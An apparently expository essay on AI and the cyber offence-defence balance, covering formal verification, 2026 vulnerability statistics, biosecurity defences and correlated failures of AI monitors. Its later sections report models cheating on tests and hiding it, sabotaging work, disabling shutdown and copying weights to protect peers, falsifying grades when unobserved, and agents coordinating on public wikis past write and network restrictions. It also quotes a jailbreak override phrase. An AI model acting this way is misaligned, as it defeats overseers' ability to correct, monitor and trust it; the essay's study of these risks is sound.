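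Formal verification has always been limited by the amount of work it takes. Verifying seL4, the secure operating system core that Peterson and colleagues admired in 2017, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Anthropic's model Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes one example, a library for RISC-V computer chips. Anthropic and Theorem proved that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

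AI suits this work because a mistake in a proof does no harm. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a small program, the proof checker, rejects any invalid proof, and the AI agent has to try again. So a model that often writes nonsense can still produce reliable proofs, as long as it eventually writes a correct one. The checker gives defenders the clear signal of success that Chismon says they usually lack.

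But the checker can only confirm the property someone wrote down. The RISC-V proof covers memory errors in one kind of program, and a program without such errors can still show a customer somebody else's records. Verified code also would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from using the valid Hugging Face credentials they found on the internet. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* treats small, widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk projects, and recommends other measures for larger programs that need protection sooner. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* is more optimistic that AI will let verification spread widely, though Galois sells verification work. Engineers also have to replace old software with the verified version.

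### What the 2026 counts show

By mid-November the public list of vulnerabilities had more than 100,000 new entries for 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks which flaws attackers use, attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that attackers were exploiting only about 1.4% of the flaws.

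That share has fallen from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4%, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's report on the first half of the year (Garrity, 2026). In those six months VulnCheck identified 495 newly exploited flaws, 10% more than in the previous six, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. Garrity concluded that the impact of AI had been "real but modest", and that giving defenders better models would probably help them more than it helped attackers.

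This is good evidence against the fear that attackers would immediately use every flaw AI found, but weaker evidence that defenders are ahead. A steady share of a growing total still means more exploited flaws, and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. Garrity notes that exploitation often begins months or years after publication, so some flaws from 2026 will be counted later. The public list also leaves out flaws that attackers have found and kept secret, which Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is about.

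However, among exploited flaws, the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Organisations meanwhile became slower to patch. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary of an annual study of data breaches, gives a median of 43 days, up from 32. A typical organisation may still patch a flaw before a typical attacker exploits it, but by a smaller margin than before. In nearly a quarter of Garrity's cases, attackers were using the flaw on or before the day it was published, which left organisations no margin.

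Attacks also seem to have increased since the summer. In early November British officials had not yet seen exploitation of software flaws rise in line with their discovery. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined hacking software originally meant for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Much of the immediate danger may therefore come from flaws that defenders already know how to fix.

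### Anthropic's unfixed flaws

The largest public record of software flaws found by AI shows how far fixing flaws can fall behind finding them. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners a powerful model, Mythos, to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of what it finds.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in the ledger, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. The ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. Another 1,654 findings were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

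The fix rate for flaws reported to maintainers is about 4%. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 217 flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic had told maintainers about 4,866 more. Dividing 217 by all 37,966 findings gives 0.6%, which is too low because most of the findings are candidates that nobody has checked. In October Anthropic had over 29,000 of them and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, and it called this human work the bottleneck. In the worked example, defenders who found 90% of the flaws and fixed 4% of those would leave attackers with 96 of their 100 flaws.

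Even 4% may be too low for defenders as a whole. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software. If Microsoft or Cisco uses Mythos to find a flaw in its own product and fixes it quietly, the ledger doesn't include it. Maintainers have also had little time to fix recently reported flaws. The ledger is therefore poor evidence about large companies but good evidence about volunteer projects, where a few maintainers must judge every report before they can repair anything. Anthropic's new scanning service is free to projects that request it, but if it sends them more reports without more help, it will mostly raise *d*.

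### How long the defender's window lasts

To use Brockman's "defender's window", defenders must find nearly every flaw that attackers could find, remove flaws faster than developers add them, and get the fixes installed before attackers have equally good tools. AI has brought the first goal much closer, and it could help with the second through verified and better-written code. Getting fixes installed in time depends more on staff, money and permission to interrupt working systems, which AI only partly provides.

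Open-weight models limit how long the window can last. AISI found that in 2025 they were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks, and that the gap had since narrowed. It cautioned, however, that open models might not match the most recent advances as quickly. The lag can also shrink without a new model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that when the consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap piece of added software then closed the gap.

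The PHP patch took ten weeks to prepare. If operators then took the median 43 days to install it, half of them would still be unprotected nearly four months after work on the patch began. A defender who starts on the day a strong new model appears also needs time to find the flaw. A six-month lag can be long enough for a single urgent repair, but it is much less likely to be enough for tens of thousands of flaws that need the same maintainers' time.

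The window also has to reopen with every large advance. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an AISI estimate that the length of security tasks models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. By the time defenders have repaired the flaws one generation of models can find, the next may find flaws the first missed. In principle, this cycle ends once few flaws remain, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts, but nobody knows how many there are.

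*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that how to push the balance further towards defence matters more than which side is ahead. Evidence from 2026 suggests that more of the effort should go into checking vulnerability reports, writing patches and installing them. Giving defenders time for this slower work is another reason to delay the release of the strongest models. That supports the complement claim while the backlog lasts.

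### Organisations that fall behind

Defenders can improve on average while some do not improve at all. A cloud company can update millions of machines from one place, while a hospital may have an old scanner whose maker no longer supplies patches. For that scanner *f* is zero, and every flaw that attackers find stays open. The hospital can separate the machine from the rest of its network or replace it, but both cost money and may interrupt treatment. A small water utility faces the same problem with control equipment bought to last for decades, and it often has no security team to notice an intruder.

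*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls such places "trailing-edge organizations". Attackers can adopt new AI tools long before these organisations can. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) says years of buying "tech on the cheap" have left British organisations with old weaknesses that AI can now uncover, and calls for urgent investment.

Geller (2026) reported in *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities in railroads* that the security firm Wiz, which Google owns, has invited all operators of critical infrastructure to apply for free AI scanning. A scan can show a water utility which of its controllers an intruder could reach, but the utility still needs someone to fix them and money for replacements. Criminals can choose their victims, so they may target hospitals and utilities more often as better-funded companies become harder to attack.

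## Which features of cybersecurity carry over to other AI dangers?

The internet keeps working despite constant break-ins, even though many hospitals and utilities are far behind on their patches. Five features of cybersecurity help explain this. Developers can often patch a flaw quickly and for everyone, and victims can usually recover. Attackers repeat themselves, so defenders learn. Most attackers want money or secrets and need the world to keep running. Defenders also know roughly what they are protecting. AI could help people create diseases, attack physical targets or manipulate the public, and AI models have weaknesses of their own. These dangers share only some of the five features.

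AI researchers were already borrowing ideas from computer security in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. OpenAI called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", another term for the coordinated disclosure of software flaws. Critics of the delay also drew on computer security to argue for openness, saying that attackers would build such models anyway and defenders needed to study them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, cautioned that software is unusually favourable to defenders.

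### Patches that reach everyone

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. The PHP repair was slow and incomplete, but software is still much easier to repair than most things.

Flaws in physical locks can be harder to fix than flaws in software. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and change the locks by hand in every building. Drones were also hard to defend against. In 2020 sites such as oil facilities had no cheap defence against them, because a drone can approach from many directions and hit many different points.

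Persuasion often exploits something that people want to keep, such as the ability to recognise one another by voice. In one fraud, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. A company can tell its staff to call back before sending money, but each company has to teach that habit separately. Software to detect artificial voices might have to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people.

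Vaccines are harder to produce and deliver than software updates. Scientists have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, and health workers then give it to people one at a time. Some viruses, including HIV, still have no vaccine. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* points out that computer users can at least choose a different operating system.

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic held back a dangerous model to give software makers time to write patches. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a 2026 commentary, considers what biologists could do with a similar delay. They could, for example, improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, check diagnostic tests and run public-health exercises. These measures would make an attack harder or the response faster, but would leave people's bodies as vulnerable as before.

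### Can developers patch an AI model?

Developers can easily deliver a patch for a closed model, but the patch rarely removes the whole weakness. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the long cycle of patching and breaking in cybersecurity. After a model's main training, developers fine-tune it with examples of harmful requests and suitable responses. The examples can't cover every way of making a request, so blocking one jailbreak may leave many similar ones open.

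The researchers' examples come from older models. GPT-4o refused a request in Japanese for tools to break a car, but when the same request also asked for the answer in English, it listed a hammer, a crowbar and a screwdriver. The researchers suspect that the model's safety training included conversations in each language but none that mixed the two. A simpler trick, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions", worked on OpenAI's models for 22 months.

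The researchers compare these attacks to memory corruption. In an older language such as C, a program can reserve space for 100 numbers and then write a 101st, which overwrites whatever the computer stored in the next space. An attacker who controls that extra number may be able to change what the program does and eventually take over the machine. Memory errors make up about 70% of reported vulnerabilities, and decades of patches and added protections have not ended them. Newer languages such as Rust are designed to prevent these errors. Rust's compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, rejects code that could misuse memory unless the programmer has marked it as unsafe.

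An equivalent for AI would likewise have to address the cause of jailbreaks. Attackers can exploit memory errors partly because computers keep instructions and data in the same memory. Similarly, a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document it is reading as one stream of text, so it may obey an instruction hidden in the document. OpenAI has trained models to prioritise the developer's instructions, but people have still found jailbreaks that exploit this mixing. The counterpart of Rust would be a model that cannot treat outside text as a command. Williams-King and colleagues recommend strictly separating instructions from data but do not describe a model that does so.

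Engineers can partly limit the harm from a manipulated model by restricting the system around it. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails but has no tool for sending anything cannot forward the user's files, however an email is worded. The drawback is that the agent also cannot send anything on the user's behalf.

Separating instructions from data would not stop a model that has unintended aims. To address that danger, the researchers point to proposals in which an AI system must supply a machine-checked proof that its planned action is safe. But specifying what counts as harm, or what a user intended, is much harder than specifying which memory a program may use. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the paper, has therefore worked on estimating an upper limit on the probability of harm, which would let a system act cautiously without a complete proof.

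AI security researchers publish somewhat more attacks than defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) examined 1,162 citations in 16 survey papers and counted 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper, though paper counts don't measure quality. More worryingly, it found that few of the protections are usable or in use. Open-weight models are even harder to protect, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) tentatively concluded that publishing AI models is more likely to favour attackers than publishing software is.

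### When one success is enough

A developer can withdraw a faulty model and restore the previous one. People who believed a false story can learn the truth, though a country cannot easily rerun an election. Deaths are irreversible. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if almost anyone could kill huge numbers of people.

A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough. Governments there could not have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the materials, and he expects that nihilists, extortionists and even curious people would have destroyed many cities. A biological weapon could be as dangerous even if it were harder to make. If five semi-skilled people could create an agent in a year that would kill billions after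 a single release, he thinks someone would probably destroy civilisation within a few years.

The threat of punishment would not prevent this, because a few people would act anyway. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they could plausibly number more than one in a million, or over 8,000 worldwide. Most would lack the necessary skills. But if 1,000 of them tried and defenders stopped 99.9% of the attempts, one would still succeed on average. That would be an excellent record against ransomware, but if the attack were a disease that kills billions, one success would be catastrophic.

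Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether it would take one of them or thousands to devastate civilisation with a given technology, and halving their number helps only if the number required falls between the old total and the new one.

His hypothesis is that continued progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless states become far better at stopping individuals and at cooperating with one another. He does not claim that this is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. As a general remedy, he describes extreme central control, with effective global governance and enough surveillance to catch anyone preparing an attack. In one scenario, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, at a cost of about $140 per person per year, or less than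 1% of the world's economic output.

Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could help a tyranny stay in power, and he does not say whether the benefits would outweigh this danger. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that people who look for overlooked benefits should also look for overlooked costs.

### Masks and clean air

Bostrom's argument is weaker if some defences work against almost any disease, because then defenders don't need to know about the attack in advance. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described such defences in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

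He accepts that attackers have a huge cost advantage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States spent well over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine. A researcher later made a related virus for about $100,000. Even if the skills required and the need to evade controls made smallpox ten times as expensive to produce, defence would cost 1,000 times as much as attack.

But an expensive defence can still work. Snyder-Beattie imagines a person in a box. An attacker and a defender can each release a substance into it, and the person probably dies. If instead ten people are in ten connected boxes and the attacker can reach only the first, the defender can save most of them by building a wall.

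A good respirator, a tight-fitting mask with filters, serves as a wall. The type he recommends blocks about 99% of particles, lasts 20 years in storage and can go six months without new filters. If an infected person and a healthy person both wear one, only about one particle in 10,000 passes between them. He thinks this would stop even measles. Cleaner indoor air would protect people when they take their masks off, and with early detection they would know when to put them on. Bostrom also recommends outbreak monitoring and better air filters, though only as partial protection.

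Snyder-Beattie presents these measures as a way to buy time until medicines are ready. They also depend on preparation, and in the COVID-19 pandemic the American national stockpile lacked enough masks even for essential workers. One of his worst cases is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that normal life uses. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might all fail to recognise them, and masks would not protect crops. Most of his programme's spending still went on prevention, including work on DNA screening and safeguards in AI models. So even a strong advocate of general defences also wants controls on access, which fits the claim that the two complement each other.

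### Do defenders learn from each attack?

Security teams see so many attacks that they can learn from their failures. Developers of AI models see plenty of jailbreaks too, but they have learned less from them. One study that Williams-King and colleagues cite tested nine attacks and four defences and found the defences "generally ineffective". Researchers had similar trouble with image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture. Attackers could make these programs give the wrong label by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers wrote some 9,000 papers on the problem without finding a satisfactory long-term defence.

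Misalignment may be harder to learn from because the model may behave well whenever it detects a test. Some malicious software already does something similar. When analysts run it inside a simulated computer to see what it does, it checks for signs of the simulation, such as an unusually small hard drive, and stays harmless if it finds them. Defenders may then first see the harmful behaviour in a real attack.

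Natural outbreaks offer useful practice for defending against engineered disease, but a deliberate attack could be worse than any outbreak before it. Sharing lessons is also riskier than in software. In 2001 Australian researchers published their discovery that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the dispute that followed. Some experts welcomed the warning that vaccines alone might not stop an altered smallpox virus, and it prompted work on drugs. Others thought the mousepox paper was only a danger to society.

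Secrecy also has drawbacks. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence because existing antitoxins did not seem to work on it. This made it harder for others to develop a treatment. When other laboratories later received samples, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins.

### Attackers who need the world to keep running

Criminals who lock a hospital's files want the hospital to keep running long enough to pay them, and propagandists usually want power in a society that still works. A state that released a contagious disease would risk infecting its own people, but that risk did not stop the Soviet Union from developing smallpox as a weapon.

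The writer Maxwell Tabarrok uses historical data to argue that new technology rarely changes the offence-defence balance. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet attackers have neither overrun the internet nor been eliminated. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. Death rates from war vary greatly from year to year, but Tabarrok finds almost no long-term trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords to tanks and air strikes. He suggests that the balance has changed little because attackers also have to defend themselves. Invaders must hold the land they take, and hackers must protect their own computers, so an invention that favours attack may not give either side much of an overall advantage.

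Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied that war deaths do not measure the offence-defence balance, because strong defences can make a war longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. He also argued that a temporary advantage can be enough to conquer or wipe out a weaker society. Many states have done this, and it did not help the victims if the conqueror's advantage later disappeared. O'Keefe had also suggested that the worst wars were becoming deadlier, but moved away from this point after a reader questioned the statistics.

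His most important objection is that an AI system might not share its victims' weaknesses. In his crude example, a system that no longer needed human workers could poison the atmosphere without much risk to itself. People would have to live in sealed environments, while the system would have little need to invent a defence against its own weapon.

Tabarrok's data is reasonable evidence about conflicts between groups of people, even when both sides use AI. It is much weaker evidence about an opponent that does not need a habitable world. It may also miss growth in the harm one person can do, since a single attacker with modern weapons can kill far more people than one with a sword. Cheap sequencing did not give anyone the expertise to make a biological weapon, but AI might.

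### How much does a defender have to guard?

A network administrator has the clear task of listing the company's servers and deciding who may use each one. The list may be incomplete, as in October, when operators did not know whether they had PHP. Defending people against manipulation is less well defined, because people should be able to change their minds when they hear a good argument. A defence therefore has to block some kinds of persuasion and allow others. Shevlane and Dafoe note that warning the public about fake text may also lead people to distrust true information.

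Michael Thiessen has argued that physical defence is even more demanding. An AI system that guards a home cannot just wait for attacks to arrive, because an attacker could cut off the electricity or destroy its processor with a laser from a distance. Thiessen concludes that the system would have to monitor and control a hugely disproportionate part of the world, possibly all of it, to truly protect one home.

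People already live in homes they could not defend alone. A household relies on an electricity company to maintain the power lines and on the police and courts to deter anyone who might cut them. A battery can cover a short power cut. A home's guard therefore needs to protect only what the household controls, as long as others protect the rest. If every guard tried to control its home's surroundings instead, the guards would soon come into conflict.

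This reply works best against people who fear punishment. Like LeCun's comparison with the police, it also relies partly on central authorities. Thiessen's argument remains strong against an attacker that cannot be deterred and can strike the shared infrastructure.

| Feature of software defence | Flaws in AI models | Engineered disease | Physical attack | Mass persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick patches for everyone | Partly, for closed models | No, but masks and clean air can buy time | Rarely | Rarely, because habits change slowly |
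| Recoverable losses | Often, if the developer can replace the model | Not when people die | For property, but not for lives | Often, but some decisions are hard to reverse |
| Attacks repeat and teach defenders | Yes for jailbreaks, though fixes spread poorly to new ones; less for misalignment | Partly, from natural outbreaks | Yes for common attacks | Yes for common scams |
| Attackers need a working world | Usually for misuse; not necessarily for misalignment | Usually for states; not for some terrorists | Usually | Usually |
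| Defenders know what to protect | Partly, because harm is hard to define | Yes for people; harder for whole ecosystems | Yes, but attackers have many routes | Only vaguely |

### The limits of defensive technology

Buterin proposes responding to these differences by speeding up technologies that favour defence. A 2026 essay from The Course Correct, republished by the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises "naive defensive acceleration", the idea that such technologies can make the world safe largely by themselves. Its main objection is that there is no single offence-defence balance to improve, because the balance depends on who is attacking whom and what they want.

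The essay gives an example with two invented rivals, Countryland and Nationplace. Nationplace is mountainous, so it can stop an invasion by spending a third of what Countryland spends on attacking. Countryland is exposed, so it would have to spend six times what Nationplace spends to stop an attack. The product of these two ratios is 2, and because this is more than 1, attack has the overall advantage and both countries have a reason to strike first. If Countryland builds walls that let it stop an attack by spending only as much as Nationplace, the product falls to a third, and both countries are better off defending.

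The walls make a biological attack more attractive to a third country, Stateground. It has a secret stock of contagious biological weapons but has never used them on Countryland, because the disease could spread back to its own people. The walls make that less likely. Respirators could create a similar problem if a government gave them only to its own population, since it would then have less to fear from a disease it released. A public software patch largely avoids this problem because rivals can install it too.

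The Course Correct calls some defensive technology very promising, especially in biology, and recommends "careful defensive steering" as part of a wider set of protections. Such technology is most clearly useful against a lone terrorist, where it is clear who is defending and a stock of vaccines threatens nobody. In conflicts between states, the essay puts more weight on alliances and on institutions that can investigate and stop threats, which it says people worried about catastrophic risks have neglected.

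## Would many AI systems fail independently of one another?

Adding another defender helps only if it catches threats that the others miss. Suppose a company has ten AI monitors watching its agents. Each monitor misses 10% of threats, and any one of them can raise the alarm. If the monitors fail independently, the chance that all ten miss a given threat is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose that half of each monitor's misses come from a shared cause, such as a kind of attack that none of them was trained on. This cause makes all ten miss the same 5% of threats. Each monitor also misses about 5.3% of the other 95%, so its total miss rate is still 10%. All ten now miss the same threat about 5% of the time. Testing any single monitor would give the same result as before, but the group fails 500 million times as often as it would if the misses were independent. Adding another ninety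 monitors with the same blind spot would leave the group's failure rate at 5%.

This assumes that threats arrive at random. An attacker who discovers the shared blind spot can use it every time.

Researchers often express a group's independence as a single number. If the errors of *n* monitors have an average correlation of *ρ* (0 when the errors are unrelated, 1 when the monitors always fail together), the group provides about as much information as this many independent monitors:

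*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

In the example, *ρ* is about 0.47, so the ten monitors are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. This figure can still overstate the group's safety. Two independent monitors would both miss only 1% of threats, but all ten of these monitors miss the same 5%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs of models are not enough to determine how often all of them fail together.

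### The warning about Windows

In a similar debate about computer security, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity* that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems and therefore had the same flaws. A spare computer protects well against random faults, because two machines rarely break at once, but it is little use against a worm if both run Windows. They argued that the Nimda and Slammer worms had spread quickly because the software on the next computer was largely predictable. They recommended using several kinds of system, as farmers grow more than one crop.

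Critics replied that diversity would not help much. In Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, a commentator named Gartenberg said that any popular operating system would attract attackers and that the real weakness was the connections between computers. He was probably right that a popular rival to Windows would also have had worms. But a worm written for one system would usually not have infected the other, which was the benefit Geer and colleagues wanted. A stronger objection is the cost, since an organisation with two systems must patch both and employ people who understand both.

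Geer lost his job at the consulting firm @Stake after the report came out. In March 2006 Microsoft announced that it would build some diversity into Windows Vista, and Geer told CIO Insight that he felt "total vindication" (*IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006). Vista loads parts of the system at different places in memory on different machines, so an exploit that works on one may fail on another, and customers do not need to buy a second product to get this diversity.

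In July 2024 a defensive product caused many computers to fail at once. A faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. The company withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Computers running other security software kept working, as did Macs.

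### How often models make the same mistake

Different AI models often make the same mistakes, so they may be less like different operating systems than they seem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. One dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong answers. Two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time, but on average the models agreed 60% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more answers to choose from, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

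Models may agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because people who write tests try to make some wrong answers tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Pairs among their 38 models still tended to agree on wrong answers more often than these estimates predicted.

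*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examines how shared mistakes affect AI oversight, meaning the use of AI models to grade or train other models. A model acting as a judge can miss errors that it would make itself. In the study, nine models graded other models' written answers to difficult questions without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's.

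More capable models may not fail more independently. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The best single model did about as well as the panel's majority vote. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the models' errors may only reflect ambiguous sentences.

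More recent models seem to be no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

In Chen's study, all 67 models, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models put that share at only 2.3%. However, 17 problems is a small number, and every model can also fail a problem because the test is faulty. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

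People share mistakes too, though apparently fewer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These experiments make it unsafe to assume that models from different companies will fail independently. But none of them tested whether models overlook the same cyberattacks, so they don't show how often a group of monitors would miss a real break-in.

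### Why the mistakes overlap

Most developers train their models on much the same text from the web. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four families of models the same questions about 300 writing systems. The models' answers were biased in nearly the same directions and by similar amounts, although the families had different developers and designs. The paper attributes this to their shared web text.

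Developers also train models on text that other models generated, which can pass on those models' errors. Kim and colleagues found a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. They knew of no public connection between the two. One model may have learned from the other, or both from a common source, but this result alone isn't enough to tell which.

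Similar training methods may contribute, although the evidence is mixed. The increase in shared mistakes that Goel and colleagues observed was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. But when Hossain and colleagues gave three open-weight models the same kind of further training, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Question difficulty seems to explain little of the overlap. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for it, the correlation between the strongest models' errors barely changed on one of their two datasets and fell slightly on the other.

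The small number of suppliers also makes AI systems less likely to fail independently. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors between models from the same company and between models with the same basic design. A customer might buy security products from ten firms and find that most of the products use the same model.

### When models cooperate

A group of monitors can also fail without a shared blind spot if one of them notices a threat but doesn't report it, or helps the agent it watches. Making monitors more accurate reduces errors, but a more capable monitor may do more harm if it sides with that agent.

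Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested how agents respond to a cheating colleague. They formed 420 teams of three agents, using seven models. Each agent had to write a short program that would pass five tests, but one test contradicted the instructions. In one task, for example, the test required the program to treat 1900 as a leap year. An honest agent had to let that test fail. A fourth agent, controlled by the researchers, posted that it had cheated, posted that it had reported the fault, or said nothing.

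With a silent colleague, 62.9% of agents cheated, compared with 66.2% after the colleague admitted cheating and 55.7% after it described an honest solution. A few models accounted for most of the change. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time with a silent colleague, 98% with a cheating one and 45% with an honest one. Some agents justified cheating as "the team norm" after a single message from a colleague.

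Models differed much more in whether they reported the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 told the user about it in 87–97% of their final reports, while the other models did so in 0–20%. GPT-5.6 Sol had nothing to report because it never opened the colleague's message. Telling the agents that a human auditor read the team's chat made no clear difference to how often they reported the cheat.

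Other experiments found models protecting one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. All eight sometimes acted to save another AI system from being shut down, though nobody had told them to. They deliberately made errors in their work, disabled the shutdown process or tried to copy the other model's weights to another server. The highest rate in any condition was 99%, which is not typical of all the tests. According to Fortune (2026), some models assigned to grade another model did so accurately when they thought people were watching, and falsified the scores when they thought nobody was.

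The researchers suggested that the models might have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", according to a later article in Fortune (2026). If so, a model might protect a human colleague just as readily as another AI. The behaviour would then not be loyalty to AI in particular, though it would still make the model a poor guard.

### The messages on public wikis

More than 90% of the agents studied had joined the Hugging Face break-in. The best-documented other case of uninstructed cooperation is the German wiki that OpenAI's agents filled in 2026. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published their investigation of the wiki on 4 September. According to noze's summary, *Agents coordinating without being told to*, they found about 18,000 messages on a handful of public wikis, posted between 11 May and 22 June under more than 3,700 names.

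Each agent had to look up American statistics and answer a series of questions, sometimes within seconds. The instructions did not mention other agents. The agents could read the web but were not supposed to write to it. However, the wiki's very old software accepts edits through the same kind of request that browsers use to read pages, so the block on writing did not stop them.

Agents asked those further ahead which questions were coming next. One warned the others to post what they knew before giving their last answer, because that answer ended the session. When the wiki's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ so that it would last longer. Another agent posted a way around the network restrictions, and 14 minutes later a third reported that it had worked.

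Noze explains the choice of meeting place with an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two strangers who must meet in a city without talking beforehand may both go to the most obvious place. Agents with the same training are likely to find the same place obvious, so on this account the similarity that makes models repeat each other's mistakes also helps them find one another.

Von Arx and her co-authors saw only what the agents posted, not their private reasoning, so they could not establish motives. Because the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, the case is weak evidence about how different companies' models would treat one another. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers later traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, but that much of it was unconfirmed and they could not link most of the new sites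 to any company.

### How many independent defenders are there?

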